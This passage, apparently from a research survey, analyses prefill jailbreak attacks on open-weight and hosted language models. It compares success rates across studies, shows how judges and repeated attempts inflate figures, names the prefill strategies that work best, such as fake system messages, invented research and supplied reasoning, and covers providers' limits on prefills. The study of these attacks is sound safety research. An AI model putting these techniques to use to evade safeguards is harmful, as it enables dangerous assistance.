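The fixed prefill had one attempt per request and the revised prefill had several. If a prefill succeeds with probability $p$ on every request and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

On this assumption, repeating the fixed phrase would succeed as often as the revised prefills after about two attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and six or seven on DeepSeek V3. Repetition alone could then explain most of the results in the table.

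But requests differ in difficulty, so repetition helps less than the formula suggests. At the other extreme, the fixed phrase might always work on 57% of the requests to DeepSeek V3 and never on the rest. Repeating it would then add nothing, and the whole gain would come from revision. The actual effect of repetition is probably between these extremes, and measuring it would require a control in which the fixed phrase gets as many attempts as the revised one.

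Each additional attempt also gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. Suppose, for example, that a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful, and that the loop runs for up to five rounds, stopping at the first reply marked harmful. A model that never gave harmful help would still appear to fail on $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 10%, of requests. An error of that size would hardly affect the conclusion for DeepSeek V3, but it could account for most of the 12% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

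In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) measure more cleanly how much a few extra attempts add. They tried three simple prefills once each on each of the first 100 AdvBench requests and counted a request as a success if any of the three worked. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model judged the replies.

| Model | Best single prefill | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 21% | 22% |
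| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 99% |

Only Llama 3.1 8B became much easier to attack with three attempts, with a gain of 13 points. The models always chose their most probable next token, so repeating one prefill would have given the same reply. The gain therefore came from using different prefills, which succeeded on partly different requests.

### Relevance to the request

The best evidence that relevance matters, with the number of attempts held equal, is still the early experiment by Vega and colleagues, in which openings written for each request beat a bare phrase of agreement by 56 points on Llama-2 7B. But those openings were also longer and already contained the beginning of an answer, which gave the model more harmful text to continue. To isolate relevance, researchers could prefill each reply with an opening of the same length written for a different harmful request.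 Li and colleagues came close to this by prefilling irrelevant text, which rarely succeeded, but that text also lacked any agreement, so it differed from the bare phrase in more than relevance.

### Wording

The three prefills that Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested all restated the request and differed mainly in punctuation and layout. Comparing their individual success rates therefore keeps relevance to the request and the number of attempts almost constant. On Qwen3-8B, the standard phrase succeeded 61% of the time and another version 98%. With 100 requests, the standard error of the lower figure is about 5 points, so chance can't explain the difference.

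No version of the opening worked best on all three models. The standard phrase worked better on Llama 3.1 8B than on Qwen3-8B, while the version that nearly always worked on Qwen3-8B was much less effective on the other two models. Qwen3-8B was the least likely to comply without an attack, so its high refusal rate did not predict how it would respond to a prefill.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggest that a prefill works less well when it is unlike the model's usual style. None of their three models naturally starts a reply with the first word of the standard phrase, even when the request is harmless. A result in Arif, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *One Word at a Time*, helps to show why style could matter. They apply Bayes' rule to prefills, and their formula can be rearranged in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

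$$\frac{P(H \mid x, \hat{y})}{P(\bar{H} \mid x, \hat{y})} = \frac{P(H \mid x)}{P(\bar{H} \mid x)} \times \frac{P(\hat{y} \mid H, x)}{P(\hat{y} \mid \bar{H}, x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the request, $\hat{y}$ is the prefill, $H$ is a harmful reply and $\bar{H}$ is a harmless one. The last fraction compares how often the model would begin harmful and harmless replies with the exact words of the prefill. A prefill helps the attacker most when the model writes it almost only before complying, even if it would rarely write it unprompted, so a phrase of agreement that the model also tends to write before a harmless evasion helps little.

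If all requests were alike, the change of wording on Qwen3-8B would have raised the odds of a harmful reply from about 1.6 to 49, a factor of 31. Requests differ, so the factor is only a rough guide, but it shows that a change that looks trivial to a reader can have a large effect on the model's replies.

Because success depends on wording, *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2025) chooses openings for each model based on how often they succeed as prefills and how likely the model is to write them. These correspond to $c$ and $s$ in the formula for imitated prefills, where an attack succeeds with probability $s \times c$. The chosen openings then serve as targets for existing attacks, including GCG, which uses gradients to search for a string that will make the model start its reply in a given way. Under a stricter definition of success, replacing GCG's standard target with these openings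 raised its success rate on Llama 3 from 14% to 80%. GCG's string goes in the user's message, so the model still had to write the opening itself.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also used GCG to search for a string of up to ten tokens to put at the start of the assistant's turn. They used 25 requests to find the string, then tested it on 100 others, so the prefill was adapted to the model but not to each request. It succeeded on 71% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 64 percentage points more than a standard GCG string in the user's message.

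Most of the advantage of placing the string in the reply rather than in the user's message depended on the wording of the target opening. The two searches had targeted slightly different compliant openings. When both used the same one, the two placements did about equally well on Llama and Gemma, and placing the string in the reply kept a clear advantage only on Qwen.

The search also took about 119 hours on a high-end graphics processor to find strings for the three models, compared with about 7 hours for the entire experiment with simple prefills. It had a higher success rate than simple prefills only on Gemma 7B, 31% compared with 22%, and the two tests used partly different requests. Gemma often wrote the compliant opening and then went back to refusing, which limits how well any opening can work.

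Tailoring the prefill to the model can also make attacks on larger models more successful. Struppek and colleagues found that some large reasoning models partly resisted generic prefills but not ones tailored to them.

### Adapting the conversation before the prefill

Arif and colleagues left the prefill much as it was and changed what came before it. Their attack rewrites the request to ask for a single word, adds several one-word answers about the harmful subject to the model's earlier turns, and then asks for a full answer in a particular format. In the strongest version, the attacker writes the one-word answers and also prefills the final reply.

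The comparison tested adapted and ordinary prefills on the same 520 AdvBench requests and 21 open-weight models, with one attempt per request for each type of prefill. Llama 3.1 70B judged the replies. The table shows the models with the largest gain and the largest loss, and three others.

| Model | Prefill alone | With the added turns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.1% | 82.7% | +44.6 points |
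| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 85.6% | +34.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 44.2% | 76.4% | +32.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0% | 85.0% | +9.0 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.3% | 68.9% | −9.4 points |

Both attacks used the same requests, so Arif and colleagues compared them with a paired test, which counts only the requests where one attack succeeded and the other failed. The added turns raised the success rate on 16 models and lowered it on five. The increase was statistically significant on 14 of the 16. Across all 21 models, the average success rate rose from 67.4% to 78.3%, but the median gain was 6.4 points, because large gains on a few Qwen models raised the average.

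The gain was large mainly where the ordinary prefill did badly. The added turns raised the success rate by an average of 26 points on the seven models where the ordinary prefill succeeded less than 55% of the time, and by less than 2 points on the ten where it succeeded more than 75% of the time.

Six of those seven weak results came from Qwen models or a model built on one. Some may reflect a prefill poorly suited to Qwen rather than real resistance. On Qwen3-8B, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis raised the success rate from 61% to 98% by changing only the layout of the opening, with no added conversation. The two studies used different judges and only some of the same requests, so their final rates are not strictly comparable. Still, on that model, the added turns might have raised success very little over an ordinary prefill with better wording.

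The comparison also doesn't show which part of the attack produced the gain. Arif and colleagues added the one-word answers, reworded the request and asked for a different format. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate stayed between 83.9% and 87.3% whether they added one word or ten, although more words should have helped if harmful context built up gradually. Most of the improvement over the ordinary prefill was therefore present with just one word, and the rewording or the format may have caused much of it. They also chose the format and the number of words by testing two of the models on AdvBench, which could slightly favour the attack in the final comparison.

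Without a prefill, the added turns were much less reliable. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, they succeeded on 3.3% of requests, even though Arif and colleagues tried three word lists and counted a success on any of them. The ordinary prefill reached 84.2% on one attempt, and the two together reached 90.6%. On Qwen3-4B, the added turns reached 95.8% without a prefill and 82.7% with one, but they had three attempts without the prefill and only one with it.

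Arif and colleagues also measured the model's activations along a refusal direction and a safety direction. Both were lowest when they combined the added turns with a prefill. The refusal result is more informative, because they derived the safety direction from the difference between safe and harmful replies, pooled across the attacks they were comparing. A more successful attack would therefore tend to score lower on the safety direction regardless of why it succeeded.

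## Success against open-weight models

Published success rates for prefill attacks on open-weight models range from under 20% to 100%. Much of the variation comes from how researchers decide whether a reply is harmful, how many attempts they allow per request, and whether the judge sees the prefill.

### Judging a reply

Searching for refusal phrases is the easiest way to count successful attacks. It is especially likely to give a wrong count for prefill attacks, because the prefill replaces the opening of the response, where those phrases usually appear.

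Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how large the error can be. They tested eight jailbreaks, none of them a prefill, on three small open-weight models with the same 50 requests. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its measured success rate was 96.0% with a phrase search, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model following a scoring guide. The researchers read one model's 50 final replies and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. For a different attack, the classifier gave a lower success rate (0%) than the language model (37.3%).

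In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (September 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. Five are sets of instructions for a general language model, and Mu ran all five on the same model. The sixth, from the HarmBench benchmark, is a classifier trained for the task. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate. On 400 labelled replies, it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench.

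The second set of labels covered 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of which were outright refusals. People labelled only 73 (22%) as successful attacks, whereas a phrase search would presumably have counted nearly all 330. The judge from JailbreakBench agreed with people on 85.5% of this set. Its published scores imply that it counted 85 replies as successes, including 30 that people had rejected, and missed 18 real successes. It would therefore report a success rate of 26%, fairly close to the human figure, despite getting 48 replies wrong.

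Each set came from researchers who had also proposed one of the judges, which could favor that judge. JADES did best on both sets, so this is unlikely to explain its lead. But neither set was built around prefills, and the judges may be less accurate on replies that start in the middle of an answer.

### Counting attempts

False positives and missed successes no longer cancel out when a single success is enough. If each of 115 independent attempts succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is

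$$1 - 0.98^{115} \approx 0.90.$$

By the same calculation, a judge that mislabels 2% of harmless replies as harmful would report success on 90% of requests after 115 attempts at each, even if the model never gave harmful help. Missing some harmful replies does little to offset this, because the judge may flag another harmful reply to the same request. Requiring two judges to agree greatly reduces false successes. If their errors were independent, both would mislabel a harmless reply 0.04% of the time, and the false success rate after 115 attempts would be about 4.5%.

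Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, with no attack. They judged the responses with a phrase search, a classifier and a language model, all of which gave a success rate of 0% with one attempt per request. With 100 attempts, the phrase search gave 100%, the classifier 80% and the language model 50%. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend comparing every attack with a baseline that has the same number of attempts, which Li and colleagues did not do when they compared fixed and revised prefills.

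### What the judge reads

Struppek and colleagues hide the prefill from the judge. This matters most when the prefill contains several hundred words of harmful text, but it also means the judge may receive only the second half of an answer.

*J-Anchor* also scores only the new text, using two judges. On Qwen3-8B, with requests from HarmBench, a short fixed prefill succeeded 69.2% of the time according to the HarmBench classifier and 62.9% according to a DeepSeek model. After 500 tokens of harmful prefill, the figures were 81.8% and 96.2%. The gap between the judges grew, and the DeepSeek model's figure became the higher one. The classifier may have had trouble with fragments of long answers, though the paper does not test this.

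### The largest study of prefill attacks

Struppek and colleagues designed their February 2026 study to avoid most of these problems. Their main test used ClearHarm, a set of 179 plainly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They combined each request with 23 kinds of prefill, which they call strategies, in five variants each. This produced 20,585 attacked replies per model, and they generated the same number without a prefill.

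Two models judged each reply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored it from 0 to 5 on how much it would help someone do harm, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful or not. In the main results, a reply counts only if gpt-oss-safeguard scored it at least 4 and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful.

Let $S(r,a)$ be 1 if at least one of the five variants of strategy $a$ succeeds on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. The study reports two success rates:

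$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{179} \sum_r S(r,a), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{179} \sum_r \max_a S(r,a).$$

The first rate is the success rate of the one strategy that works on the most requests. The second is the share of requests on which at least one strategy works. For the baseline, the researchers split the 115 attempts without a prefill into 23 groups of five and calculated the same two rates.

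| Model | No prefill: best group of five | No prefill: any of 115 | Best strategy | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

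The paper's main text puts the best strategy on Qwen3-Next Instruct above 90%, but its detailed results give the 87.2% shown here.

Prefilling raised the final success rate by 91 percentage points for Kimi-K2-Thinking but only 16 for DeepSeek-R1. Even without prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help with most requests if asked often enough.

Repeated attempts also helped much more on some models than on others. On GLM-4.7, the best group of five attempts without a prefill succeeded on 28 requests, and all 115 attempts combined succeeded on only 29. The model seems to answer a few requests nearly every time and refuse the rest nearly every time, so its attempts are far from independent. On DeepSeek-R1, the same increase in attempts raised the number of successful requests from 96 to 149.

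A second set of 313 requests, from StrongREJECT, covers a wider range of subjects, including fraud, disinformation and hate. Success rates on this set were lower for most of the six models but still high. Depending on the model, the best strategy succeeded on 41.9% to 85.9% of requests, and at least one strategy succeeded on 79.6% to 96.5%.

The baseline also shows why the study needed two judges. Without a prefill, the success rate for Qwen3-Next Instruct was 69.8% according to Qwen3Guard alone, 11.2% according to gpt-oss-safeguard alone, and 7.3% when both had to agree. Qwen3Guard's figure was the same for the best group of five as for all 115 attempts, so it was probably flagging responses to the same requests each time rather than making random mistakes. Such errors are not independent, and a second judge would not always remove them.

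### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

On most of the reasoning models, the prefill came at the start of the reasoning stage. Successful attacks usually produced nearly all their harmful content there, and the final answer was often a refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted replies that ended in a refusal as successes because the reasoning typically contained well-organised instructions or working code.

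That is a reasonable choice for open-weight models, since anyone who runs the model can read everything it generates. The same reply might be useless to an attacker on a service that hides the reasoning. The paper does not report how many successful attacks ended in a refusal, so readers cannot calculate a success rate for final answers from its figures.

This pattern may help explain the low figure for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The best strategy against it succeeded on 87.7% of requests according to gpt-oss-safeguard and 97.2% according to Qwen3Guard, but on only 32.4% when both judges had to count the same reply as a success. The researchers instructed gpt-oss-safeguard to count harmful instructions even if a refusal followed. Qwen3Guard used its built-in categories, so the two may have treated such replies differently.

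Results for an older model, Qwen3 14B, support this explanation. When the prefill was in the reasoning, the judges' separate figures were 91.1% and 98.3%, and their joint figure was 55.3%. Placing the prefill after the reasoning stage hardly changed the separate figures (90.5% and 100%) but raised the joint figure to 89.4%. For DeepSeek-R1, however, the same change lowered the joint figure from 96.1% to 66.5%. The two separate figures may also describe different prefills, because each comes from the strategy that did best according to that judge.

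Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted better than the other models in the table, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The researchers intended the joint figure as a cautious lower bound.

### Model size

Larger models were generally no harder to attack with prefills. The Llama 3.1 chat models show this most clearly.

| Llama 3.1 Instruct | No prefill: best group of five | No prefill: any of 115 | Best strategy | Any strategy |
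|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 67.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| 70B | 36.3% | 81.0% | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| 405B | 23.5% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.2% |

Without a prefill, the largest model gave harmful help 43.5 points less often than the smallest. With the best prefill strategy, the gap shrank to 2.2 points, as shallow alignment predicts.

The share of requests on which at least one strategy worked is a poor way to compare most of these families, because rates close to 100% can hide real differences between models. Qwen3-2507 Thinking was one family that stayed well below 100%, and attacks succeeded more often against its larger models. At least one strategy worked on 69.8% of requests to the 4-billion-parameter version, 77.7% to the 30-billion version and 84.4% to the 235-billion version. The order was the same on StrongREJECT.

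Struppek and colleagues suggest that this might be due to the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only part of the network. But other models with that design, including gpt-oss and Kimi-K2-Thinking, complied with almost every request, so the design does not reliably protect a model or predict how its vulnerability changes with size.

### Which openings worked

Success varied greatly between strategies. On average across the six models in the first table, a generic phrase of agreement worked on 19.6% of requests, and one that named the subject of the request worked on 47.1%. Both had five variants per request, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference. The openings that Vega and colleagues wrote for each request contained the start of an answer, but here, naming the subject was enough to raise the success rate.

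More elaborate openings did even better. The three most successful strategies were imitating a message from the system (73.7% average success), citing invented research (67.5%) and announcing that instructions would follow (67.3%). Prefills that garbled the text, for example by reversing words or splitting them with punctuation, did badly. No strategy was best on every model. Switching to another language, for instance, worked well on gpt-oss and Kimi-K2-Thinking but not generally.

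Nearly all of the 23 strategies behind these results open with compliance, by agreeing to the request, claiming permission for it or beginning to answer it. Only the one with encyclopedic text starts with unrelated harmless material, and none starts with a refusal. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* has since used the same strategies to test defences, so it also leaves attacks with safe openings mostly untested. Lyu and colleagues found that a preceding refusal made little difference to a harmful prefill on older models. If that also holds for newer models, attacks with a safe opening should succeed about as often as those with a compliant one, but the February study cannot confirm this.

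### Skipping the reasoning

The gpt-oss models resisted prefills placed in their reasoning. With all 23 strategies available, the attack succeeded on 25.1% of requests to gpt-oss-120b. The model usually explained briefly why it could not help and then refused. When Struppek and colleagues left the reasoning stage empty and prefilled the final answer, the success rate rose to 100%.

Even without a prefill, removing the model's reasoning raised the attack success rate from 0.6% to 29.6% over 115 attempts. Much of this model's resistance therefore depends on reasoning about the request before it answers, and an attacker who controls the model's input can remove that step.

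Skipping the reasoning also made the model less capable. With its reasoning intact and no prefill, gpt-oss-120b solved 96.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. With the reasoning stage empty, almost every strategy lowered that score, by 10 to 54 percentage points. The three strategies that worked best on average lowered it by 17.4, 37.7 and 33.9 points. The reasoning was empty in every case, so the differences between strategies must come from the prefills.

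Scores fell by an average of 14.8 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. The two Qwen3-Next models did not skip their reasoning, and their mathematics scores hardly changed except with prefills that disrupted the text.

This loss may not matter for many harmful requests. The researchers point out that the ClearHarm requests depend more on factual knowledge than on long reasoning. The loss might be much greater on tasks that need many correct steps, and the 100% success rate could overstate what an attacker would gain on those tasks.

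A prefill tailored to gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 92.2% of requests and avoided most of the loss on MATH-500, where the score fell by only 4.8 points. Harmful replies averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general strategies. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored prefill succeeded on 54.8% of requests, 22.4 points more than the best general strategy, and a further change raised that to 83.8%. The strongest resistance in the study was therefore partly due to prefills that did not suit the model.

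### Prefilling compared with editing the weights

Someone who has downloaded a model can also remove its refusals by editing its weights. Struppek and colleagues compared this method with prefilling by testing edited versions of three models, with five attempts per request and no prefill. The edited Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful help with 78.2% of requests, the edited Qwen3-Next Instruct with 91.6%, and the edited gpt-oss-120b with 98.3%.

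The paper describes these rates as roughly equal to those for prefilling with every available strategy, but prefilling had 115 attempts. The best single prefilling strategy had five attempts, and its rates of 32.4%, 87.2% and 90.5% were lower on all three models. With equal attempts, editing the weights worked much better than prefilling on Qwen3-Next Thinking and slightly better on the other two.

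Whether prefilling or editing gave better replies depended on the model. GPT-5.2 compared pairs of successful replies for clarity, completeness and depth. For gpt-oss-120b, it chose the prefilled model's reply in 86.9% of cases. It chose the edited model's reply in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. With tailored prefills, the prefilled Qwen3-Next Thinking won 28.5% of its comparisons.

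### Limits of the evidence

Most of the requests in the study were general questions, and none tested highly specialised technical work. Struppek and colleagues expect the attacks to work on harder requests too, but acknowledge that success rates and quality could differ. They also relied on automated judges. When they checked the judgements by hand, they found a few errors in both directions, which they thought were too rare to affect the overall pattern.

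The researchers did not check whether the harmful replies were factually correct, because that would have required sensitive expertise. They expect most to be correct, since the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. That assumption is reasonable for Qwen3-Next, whose test scores held up under most prefills. It is weaker for gpt-oss-120b with its reasoning skipped, because its accuracy on harmless problems fell sharply in that condition.

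### Models released later in 2026

Later open-weight models are still vulnerable to prefill attacks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every direct request, but a prefill attack succeeded 99.6% of the time.

They ran the test through DeepSeek's own service, which accepts prefills, so it also shows that no safeguard outside the model stopped the attack. Two attacks without a prefill succeeded 99.6% and 100% of the time. The simpler one took about 15 minutes to prepare, compared with 150 minutes for the prefill attack. DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore seems to have weak safeguards in general, and an attacker would not have needed a prefill to get past them. The published account does not give the number of requests or attempts per request.

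*J-Anchor* provides a more controlled comparison on small models, including two from 2026, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. Each request got one attempt, and the models always output their most probable next token. The short prefill was the same for every request, while the long one was 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows success on the 313 StrongREJECT requests, as judged by the HarmBench classifier.

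| Model | No prefill | Short fixed prefill | 500-token prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 67.7% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 77.3% | 91.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0% | 82.7% | 92.3% |

The two newer models refused every request without a prefill, but the short prefill succeeded against both more often than against the older models. On two other sets of requests, Gemma 4 was again the most vulnerable to the short prefill, with attack success rates of 80.5% and 89.0%, while Qwen3.5-4B resisted it slightly better than Qwen3-8B. The results give no sign that newer models are improving, though they do not show that they are getting worse.

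These rates are far above the 19.6% that the February study found for generic agreement, even though each request got only one attempt. The fixed prefill in *J-Anchor* contained more than a phrase of agreement, and the models it tested were much smaller. The researchers also switched off reasoning in the two Qwen models, which may have made them easier to attack.

Qwen3.5-4B scored 98.57 out of 100 for resistance to three other families of jailbreak in *aiXamine* (2026), a broad safety evaluation. This was higher than GPT-5 and slightly higher than Claude 4.5. In *J-Anchor*, with one short prefill, the same model gave harmful replies to between 64.2% and 79.0% of requests, depending on the request set. The two evaluations used different requests and judges, but such a wide gap suggests that a high score against other jailbreaks poorly predicts how a model will respond to a prefill.

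## Success against hosted models and the limits providers set

An attacker can write part of a hosted model's reply only if the provider allows it, and fewer providers now do. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) reports success rates from about 1% to 99% against three models whose services still accepted prefills in 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

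### Supplying the reasoning as well as the opening

All three models can reason before they answer. Brůna and colleagues tested whether an attacker gains anything by writing that reasoning too. They tried 100 AdvBench requests with no opening, with a fixed phrase of agreement, and with a phrase that also named the subject of the request. They ran each version with and without invented reasoning that planned a harmful answer, for a total of six conditions per model and 1,800 cases. Four Gemini cases produced no usable reply.

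A model without safety training wrote the reasoning for each request. DeepSeek's service lets users fill in the reasoning stage. The other two services don't, so the researchers put the invented reasoning in the reply, before any opening.

The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read only the text that the attacked model added. It labeled a response a partial success if the model wrote more than one sentence of harmful content and then stopped. The table leaves out partial successes.

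| Model | Reasoning supplied | No opening | Fixed opening | Opening naming the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | No | 1% | 78% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Yes | 1% | 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 0% | 19% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | 0% | 65% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Naming the subject nearly tripled the success rate on DeepSeek V4 Flash. On Gemini it added 5 points, which could be chance with 100 requests. Supplied reasoning had no effect without an opening. With one, it succeeded on 57% of the requests where the fixed opening had failed on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and on 95% of those on Gemini.

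The formula for imitated prefills, in which an attack succeeds with probability $s \times c$, helps to separate these effects. When the attacker writes the opening, $s$ is 1 and the table gives $c$ directly. For the fixed opening on DeepSeek V4 Flash, supplied reasoning raised $c$ from 0.19 to 0.65. When the attacker supplies only the reasoning, the model has to write its own opening, so $s$ matters again. No successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If $c$ was still 0.65, then

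$$s \le \frac{0.03}{0.65} \approx 0.05.$$

The invented reasoning therefore made the model far more likely to continue a compliant opening and hardly any more likely to write one.

### Finished and unfinished sentences

Brůna and colleagues attribute this to where the attacker's text stops. The invented reasoning always ended with a complete sentence, which many different words can follow, including the first words of a refusal. The fixed opening broke off in the middle of a clause, where few words fit and most of them continue the answer.

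They did not measure the next-token probabilities, and another explanation of their results is possible. The final answer begins where the reasoning ends, and refusal is concentrated at the start of an answer, so the model might have refused there even if the reasoning had stopped mid-sentence.

The results for the two openings also don't fully fit the explanation. The opening that named the subject lacked only a full stop to be a complete sentence, yet on DeepSeek V4 Flash it did much better than the fixed opening, which broke off. Counting partial successes narrows the gap. With the fixed opening, DeepSeek V4 Flash began to write harmful content in 41% of cases, including partial successes in 22%. With the other opening, it did so in 58%, including partial successes in 2%. An unfinished phrase may determine the next few words but not the rest of the reply. A direct test would use the same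 opening twice, once with a full stop and once cut short.

If the explanation is right, a safe opening should do little for the attacker by itself, though this is an inference because the study included no attacks with safe openings. After a refusal or a harmless answer that ends in a full stop, the model can still refuse, continue harmlessly or end the reply. Any success would therefore depend on unfinished harmful text after the shift point. The insertion attack fits this pattern, because the harmful span succeeded about as often with a refusal before it as without one. Pseudo-termination fits it badly, because a finished safe answer should make a refusal easier. But if refusal depends on the start of the answer rather than the end of a sentence, a full stop halfway through a reply would protect the model much less.

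### How far the result for Claude Haiku 4.5 goes

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a fully harmful reply in 3 of the 400 cases with a prefilled opening. It probably did so without reasoning first, since it accepts a prefill only when its reasoning is off, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*. Its resistance therefore differs from that of gpt-oss-120b, which lost most of its resistance once an attacker skipped the reasoning stage.

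Brůna and colleagues conclude that developers can fix the vulnerability at scale, and suggest that the model may have some ability to notice text it did not write. However, a filter outside the model could produce the same test results. Users cannot switch off Claude's safeguards, whereas Google leaves its adjustable safety filter for Gemini 3 off by default. Some of the gap between 1% and 99% may therefore come from the services rather than the models. Up to 8% of Haiku's replies in a single condition were partial successes that broke off, and either a filter or the model itself could have stopped them.

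The attack was also fairly easy to prepare for. AdvBench and the openings that name each subject have been public since 2023, so developers could have trained against both. None of the openings contained a long stretch of a harmful answer, and the researchers did not revise openings that failed. Long stretches of harmful answers greatly weakened Claude Sonnet 4 in tests by Zhang and colleagues, but nobody has published the same test on Haiku 4.5.

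Brůna and colleagues also suggest that DeepSeek V4 Flash resisted better than Gemini because its reasoning sometimes brought it back to a safe reply. But a prefilled answer normally comes after the reasoning stage, so DeepSeek may have had no chance to reason. The two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate one cause.

The automatic judge seems reliable enough for differences this large. One of the researchers scored 100 DeepSeek replies by hand and agreed with the judge on 92, but did not repeat the check on the other two models.

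### Which services accept prefills

DeepSeek still accepts prefills for its V4 models. Brůna and colleagues report that OpenAI's two main interfaces ignore any reply text the user supplies and start a fresh reply, and Google's own interface for Gemini 3 no longer accepts prefills.

Starting with the Claude 4.6 generation and Claude Mythos Preview, a request that ends with an unfinished reply (a prefill) returns an error, according to Anthropic. Among newer models, the *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists prefills among the settings that cause an error, and Anthropic gives the same rule for Claude Fable 5.1. Haiku 5.5 rejects a prefill even with its reasoning off. Haiku 4.5 is the only model in Anthropic's current line-up that still accepts one.

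A restriction on prefills has to cover every route into the model, because an attacker needs only one that still accepts them. Providers often offer one model through several interfaces and through other companies' cloud platforms. A provider also can't restrict prefills on downloaded copies. DeepSeek V4 Flash is an open-weight model, so DeepSeek could stop accepting prefills on its own service without affecting anyone who runs the model elsewhere.

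Anthropic has since restricted changes to a conversation that contains the model's reasoning. Each block of reasoning from Claude Opus 5.5 carries a record of the model that produced it, and the service checks whether anything earlier in the conversation has changed since the block was produced. If so, it returns an error or drops the block, depending on the account and its settings, as Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains. The ban on such changes applies to new accounts for Opus 5.5 and three other recent models, and to all accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*.

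Anthropic presents the check only as a measure against distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. But the check should also make it harder to pass off invented reasoning as Claude's own. That could matter for prefill attacks, given how much supplied reasoning helped on the other two models.

### What developers lost

A prefill guaranteed the first words of a reply, whereas a model can disobey an instruction. Anthropic explains the removal by the progress of its models, which now follow instructions well enough that most uses no longer need a prefill. It recommends a different replacement for each use:

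| Former use of the prefill | Replacement |
|---|---|
| JSON and other fixed formats | Structured outputs, a feature that holds the reply to a given schema |
| Sorting items into categories | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only the valid labels |
| Skipping the preamble | An instruction in the system prompt |
| Resuming an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks for the rest |
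| Reminders in a long conversation | Text in the user's turn |
| Avoiding unnecessary refusals | A clear request, since newer models refuse more appropriately |

Structured outputs again guarantee the data format. The other replacements for prefilling depend on the model following instructions, and Anthropic advises developers to delete any preamble the model still writes. Resuming an interrupted reply has changed the most. The model used to continue from the exact token where the text stopped, but now it reads that text as a quotation and starts a new turn.

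The change also broke software that was not meant to use prefills. Agno, a framework for building AI agents, sometimes sent Claude a conversation that ended with one of the model's own messages. With the 4.6 models, this caused malformed requests or silent failures. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes the fix, which adds a user message to the end of such conversations. The fix covers Anthropic's own service and Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

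The limits also affect safety researchers, who can now test prefill attacks on only one current Claude model, Haiku 4.5, without special access. Evidence about the others has to come from Anthropic or from testers it gives access to.

### Prefill tests in system cards

Some of that evidence appears in system cards, the reports that developers publish on the tests they ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of one model. Most of the tests used Mythos 5, which lacks the extra safeguards around Fable 5.

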